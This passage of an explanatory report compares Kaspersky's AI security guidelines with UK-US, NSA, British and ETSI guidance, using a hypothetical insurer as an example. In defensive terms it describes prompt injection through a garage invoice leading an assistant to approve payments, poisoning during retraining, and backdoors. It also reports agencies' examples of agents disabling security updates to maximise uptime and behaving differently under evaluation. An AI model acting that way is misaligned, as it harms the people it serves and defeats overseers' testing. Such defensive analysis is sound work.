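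David C's main advice is to restrict what the system can do when an attack on the model succeeds. A model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While the assistant reads the garage's invoice, it should be able to do only what the garage could do, so it could not open other customers' claims. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, since an attacker's text might cause the model to ignore it. The insurer should also log failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers usually need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

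### Testing, drift and going back

None of these defences is complete, so the insurer has to find out how its models behave in its own business. In its blog post, Kaspersky recommends testing a model on inappropriate queries as well as on the organisation's own data. A model that recognises damage well in its developer's photographs may do badly on the insurer's, which customers take at night, in the rain and with old phones.

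Kaspersky also calls for partitioning datasets properly. The insurer should reserve some claims for testing only, because a model can memorise the examples it has seen and so score well on them. Photographs of the same accident should go into the same set. The test claims should also be more recent than the training claims, since the model will have to judge future claims.

A model that passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without an error could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%, or 300 mistakes in 100,000 claims. Such a test also will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the test photographs contains the trigger.

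After launch, the model may become less accurate without any attack, as customers buy new kinds of car, repair prices rise, or a hailstorm causes damage that was rare in the training data. This is called data drift. The insurer can watch for it by comparing new photographs with old ones, and by having staff judge a random sample of claims each month and comparing their decisions with the model's.

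The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but attackers can exploit that too. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial plants that engineers regularly retrain as conditions change. An attacker can feed in false sensor readings during retraining so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal. The insurer should therefore check new training data and run the same trusted tests on every retrained model, along with tests on recent claims.

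If the new version does worse, the company should be able to return to the previous one, as Shlychkova advised. To do that, it needs to keep the old model, its settings and a record of its training data. Going back does not recover money already paid to fraudsters, and it helps against poisoning only if the earlier version predates the poisoned data. It also brings back any weaknesses the old model had in judging hail damage.

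### Reports of flaws and bias

Customers and outside researchers will notice problems that the insurer's tests miss. The reporting channel that Kaspersky recommends is also meant for biases, which can arise when the training data does not represent everyone. A customer might report that the model keeps rejecting photographs of older cars. Kaspersky also recommends bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws.

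According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, an audience member at the workshop from an AI security firm doubted that this would work. He said that conventional software responds the same way to the same request, but an AI model's answers vary, and flaws return after developers think they have fixed them. He added that companies running reporting programmes refuse to accept bias as a flaw.

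The first objection is serious for testing. Suppose the assistant reveals private data in 5% of its replies to a certain question. If an engineer attempts a repair that does nothing and asks the question again, there is a 95% chance of a safe answer. The chance of 20 safe answers in a row is still 36%, and it takes about 60 to bring that chance below 5%. Different wordings of the question need separate tests.

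Shlychkova agreed that AI security is different and described how Kaspersky handles it in its own products. Several models check one another, and human experts review the results and can step in, because "100% confidence is not there".

This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it doesn't show whether a repair has worked. Its value also depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks will get past both. But attacks often transfer from one model to another, and the second model adds almost nothing if the same photographs fool both.

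Human review also has limits, as Stephens had pointed out earlier in the session. She mentioned an AI system for choosing military targets whose human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision, and asked how many people it would take to audit 10 million queries a day. At 20 seconds each, it would take nearly 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The insurer's staff could check every large payment, but not every sentence its assistant writes.

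Shlychkova largely conceded the point about bias reports. She said that big companies had taken two years to start vulnerability reporting and that people would have to keep pushing. The insurer need not wait for its suppliers to change their minds. It can accept bias reports about its own service, check whether the model rejects claims for older cars more often than staff do, and send those claims to a person until it has a better model.

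## How they compare with the UK and US guidelines

The closest official counterpart to Kaspersky's document is the UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023, about a year before Kaspersky launched its guidelines in Riyadh. The NCSC published it with the US agency CISA and 21 partner agencies. The 23 agencies come from 18 countries, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Chile. Seventeen companies and research organisations helped them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

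The agencies sort their 17 recommendations by the stages of an AI system's life. Design covers the choices an organisation makes before building, such as whether to train a model, adapt one or rent access to one. Development covers suppliers and record-keeping. Deployment covers protecting the servers and the model, testing the system and preparing for incidents. Operation covers monitoring the system, updating it and sharing lessons learned.

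The table shows where Kaspersky's nine areas fall in this scheme.

| Kaspersky's area | UK-US stage | Closest UK-US recommendations | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness and training | Design | Raise staff awareness | Very little |
| Threat modelling and risk assessment | Design | Model the threats | Kaspersky suggests methods such as STRIDE; the agencies also ask about harm to wider society |
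| Infrastructure security | Deployment | Secure the infrastructure | Kaspersky names encryption, two-factor authentication and zero trust; the agencies ask for "appropriate access controls" |
| Supply chain and data security | Design and development | Design for security; secure the supply chain | Kaspersky names safetensors; the agencies ask for scanning and isolation |
| Testing and validation | Deployment and operation | Release responsibly; monitor behaviour | Kaspersky wants tests on the organisation's own data; the agencies want red teaming, in which testers play the attacker |
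| Vulnerability reporting | Operation | Collect and share lessons | Kaspersky includes reports of bias |
| Defence against attacks specific to machine learning | Design, deployment and operation | Weigh security when choosing a model; protect the model; monitor inputs | Kaspersky names distillation; the agencies dwell more on theft of models and training data |
| Updates and maintenance | Operation | Secure updates | Kaspersky stresses installing updates; the agencies stress supplying them to customers |
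| Compliance | None of its own | None; legal requirements are one design consideration | Kaspersky wants regular legal audits |

Both Kaspersky's guidelines and the UK and US guidelines recommend training staff, modelling threats, vetting suppliers, restricting access to servers, monitoring the model and patching software. This overlap is unsurprising because most of these are ordinary security practices.

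Five of the 17 recommendations in the UK and US guidelines have no counterpart among Kaspersky's headings. They concern tracking assets, documenting models and data, managing technical debt, planning for incidents and making safe use easy for customers. Comparing headings is a crude measure, though, and can miss overlap. For example, Shlychkova told the workshop that organisations running their own models should back them up, which is part of protecting assets.

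### Who is responsible for security

The agencies say more than Kaspersky about suppliers' responsibilities to their customers. They define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. By this definition, the insurer is a provider to its policyholders. It is also a user of the downloaded model, because the agencies count a company that builds on someone else's component as a user of that component.

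The UK and US guidelines say that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users can seldom see enough of the component to judge its risks. The provider should build in protections and make the most secure setting the default. If it cannot remove a risk, it should tell users about it and advise them how to use the component safely.

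PyTorch's restriction on pickle files is a default of this kind. It protects engineers who don't know that pickle files can be dangerous, although developers who build on PyTorch can turn it off, as Flair's maintainers did.

The agencies also want developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a type of checksum, for each model file as soon as they finish training it. Without a published hash, the insurer has nothing to check its download against. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, but not that the original was harmless.

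The agencies' advice doesn't help much if the supplier ignores it. Someone who uploads a free model to Hugging Face has no contract with the insurer and may never have read it. In that case Kaspersky's advice on trusted sources and safe formats is more useful, because the insurer has to protect itself.

The agencies treat security incidents as inevitable. They want plans for different scenarios, trained responders and offline backups, and they want providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. The insurer's staff, for example, would need to know in advance who could switch off the model if someone tampered with it, and how to handle claims without it.

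Technical debt is the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. For example, the insurer's engineers might build the assistant around an old version of a library to meet a launch date, then find a year later that they cannot install a security fix without rebuilding half the assistant. The agencies expect AI projects to carry a lot of this debt because they move fast and lack settled standards. Stephens raised the same problem in Riyadh, where she put technical debt at 40 to 50%. She said an organisation spending a million on a project should keep half a million for upgrades and retraining, though she gave no source for the figure.

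### General aims and named methods

Kaspersky's guidelines name a specific method more often than the UK and US guidelines do. For example, the UK and US agencies tell organisations to treat an imported model as untrusted code, scan it and open it in isolation, while Kaspersky tells them to use the safetensors file format. Switching to safetensors is quick and removes the danger of commands hidden in a pickle file. The insurer should do this and also open the model in isolation, which takes more work but limits the damage from dangers that safetensors doesn't remove, such as harmful code in the files that accompany the weights.

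Specific advice can also be wrong. Kaspersky recommends distillation as a defence, although researchers had defeated it years earlier. The UK and US agencies do not mention distillation. They list adversarial training only as something to consider when choosing a model, and they tell organisations to revisit such choices as research advances. Their advice has dated less as a result, but it gives engineers less guidance on what to do.

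Kaspersky's guidelines are wider in scope in two respects. The agencies explicitly exclude tests of fairness and safety from their guidelines, whereas Kaspersky wants users to be able to report bias. Kaspersky also treats legal compliance as a separate area. Both matter in the insurer's case, because a model that keeps rejecting photographs of older cars could cause the insurer legal trouble even without an attacker.

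The two texts also differ on whether to use AI. The agencies want an organisation to be confident that AI is the best way to do the task before it designs anything. Kaspersky also asks it to weigh gains against losses, but lists the risk of not using AI first.

### Was there a gap?

The UK-US guidelines are strong evidence against Kaspersky's claim that organisations building on existing models lacked guidance. The agencies wrote them mainly for providers who use hosted models or reach models through an outside API, a connection that lets one program use another. The guidelines explicitly cover systems built on other people's tools and services. They apply to the insurer with its downloaded model, and would still apply if it rented access to a commercial one.

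*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is even closer to Kaspersky's subject than the UK-US guidelines are. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and it appeared eight months before the Riyadh launch. It is for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems developed by someone else, and it expands the deployment and operation parts of the UK-US guidelines.

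Much of its advice is as concrete as Kaspersky's. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to:

- ask the system's main developer for a threat model, and write security requirements into contracts
- inspect a downloaded model in a secure development zone before running it on the company's network
- use two-factor authentication that resists phishing
- prepare to return quickly to the last version that worked properly
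- hire outside experts to attack the system before it goes live

They also recommend zero trust and mention safetensors, though only in an example about encrypting model files.

The NSA text has a narrower audience. The agencies say it best suits organisations that run models developed elsewhere on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. They say it does not apply to companies that only use AI systems deployed by others. Some of the measures would be excessive for the insurer, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the model's weights, or shielding hardware against attackers who pick up its electromagnetic signals.

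Kaspersky's best reply is that official guidance existed but was too long or too abstract for ordinary organisations. Stephens's complaint about 93 controls and 108 subcategories supports this, since writing 93 policies that nobody reads doesn't make a company safer. She wanted versions for people with different levels of expertise. She also objected that organisations using the ISO and NIST frameworks set the scope themselves, so they can leave out effects on the rest of society.

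Her figures, however, describe those two frameworks, not the UK-US guidelines, which give 17 recommendations in eight pages. The NSA text's conclusion is on page nine. Kaspersky's document is "over 10 pages" long, so it is no shorter than either.

The better argument for Kaspersky's guidelines is that they are concrete. They are more specific than the UK-US guidelines and less demanding than the NSA's, so they fill a gap for a company with a small security team that needs a basic list. That gap is much smaller than the one Kaspersky described. Kaspersky's launch-day blog post cites several governments' rules on AI, but not the UK-US or NSA guidelines.

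### A vendor and 23 state agencies

Nobody has to follow either set of guidelines. They differ in who stands behind them, and Kaspersky has a product to sell.

Kaspersky advertises its AI security services, called Kaspersky AIST, on a page titled *Secure AI for users and developers*. The services correspond closely to the guidelines. A customer can pay Kaspersky to analyse threats to an AI system, check training data, test a model against adversarial inputs, monitor a model in use or audit it for legal compliance. An organisation that lacks the staff to follow the guidelines is therefore a potential customer.

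Kaspersky also uses the document as marketing. In March 2025, *Guidelines For Secure Development And Deployment Of AI Systems* (2025) appeared as an e-book on Bitpipe, a library of vendor papers on Computer Weekly's website. The company is fairly open about its commercial interest. It introduces a later article on AI agents by promising to explain which problems readers can solve with security tools they already have, "(primarily ours)".

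Kaspersky's commercial interest is a reason to check its individual recommendations, but state agencies with nothing to sell recommend most of the same things. Its claims for its services need more care. AIST offers to find and remove malicious behaviour hidden in a neural network "without compromising the model's performance". The AIST page gives no test results, and research on poisoning suggests that backdoors are difficult to remove reliably.

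Companies also contributed to the UK-US guidelines, including some that sell the models the agencies want to make safer. But the agencies published the guidelines in their own names, and the text assigns more responsibility to such companies.

### What governments did next

Shlychkova had hoped that governments would adopt or promote Kaspersky's text, but two years on, there is no sign that any has. The American ban on Kaspersky's products probably made adoption less likely, at least among US allies. Kaspersky itself still promotes the text. Euro Security's *Kaspersky calls for greater transparency in the use of artificial intelligence* lists it as one of two basic documents that the company offers to businesses.

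Saudi Arabia, which hosted the launch, has been writing its own guidelines. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) has four parts, on governance, defence, resilience and third parties.

The UK-US guidelines have had more influence. The UK government built on them in its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has 13 principles. In a public consultation before the code was published, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan.

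The code adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life. An organisation that retires a model must securely delete the data and settings that go with it. The 2023 text mentioned retirement only in passing, under technical debt. Another new principle covers human responsibility. If an organisation relies on people to catch a model's mistakes, it must build the system so that they can. At the insurer, a reviewer might need to see which part of a photograph led the model to approve a claim.

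Some of the code's requirements are more specific than anything in the UK-US guidelines or Kaspersky's summaries. Developers who train on public data must document where they got it. The code recommends that they record each web page's address and the date they copied it, so that they can later check whether a newly discovered poisoning attack affected their data. An organisation that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the decision in writing and share its reasons with the people who use the system. The code also states that organisations using only third-party AI components are likely to fall within its scope, so official UK guidance is likely to cover Kaspersky's readers.

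The British government then took the code to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes the first version, a technical specification that divided the 13 principles into 72 items an organisation could track. ETSI adopted a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

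The ETSI standard's sources include the UK-US guidelines and documents from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia, but none are from Kaspersky. This is only weak evidence of how ETSI regarded Kaspersky's work, because the standard largely follows the British code, which was almost finished when Kaspersky published its guidelines.

The ETSI standard is detailed enough to audit a supplier against, unlike advice to apply "appropriate" controls. ETSI has a companion document on checking whether a system meets the standard, so the insurer could require a supplier to comply and have someone verify it. Stephens might still find the standard's 72 items little better than 93 controls.

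Official guidance now also covers AI agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them broad access. The 2023 guidelines call for limits on what an AI component can do, but neither they nor Kaspersky's summaries restrict the kinds of task an organisation may give it.

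The agencies worry most about an agent's permissions. Suppose the insurer let its assistant arrange repairs and pay garages. A garage cannot approve its own invoice, but it could send a message that tricks the assistant into approving it. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, because someone with few permissions misuses a program that has more. The logs would show an ordinary payment by a trusted account, so staff might not notice for weeks. The agencies warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts up, and against letting several agents share the same credentials. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they also want a person to approve any action with serious consequences.

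Agents can also do damage without an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require a restart. They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which would weaken the pre-release testing that Kaspersky and the 2023 guidelines both recommend. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on agents used in cyber defence, including ways to interrupt or stop them.

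By these standards, the insurer should not let its assistant pay garages at all, because the payments are not low-risk and the assistant would have to read sensitive claims files.
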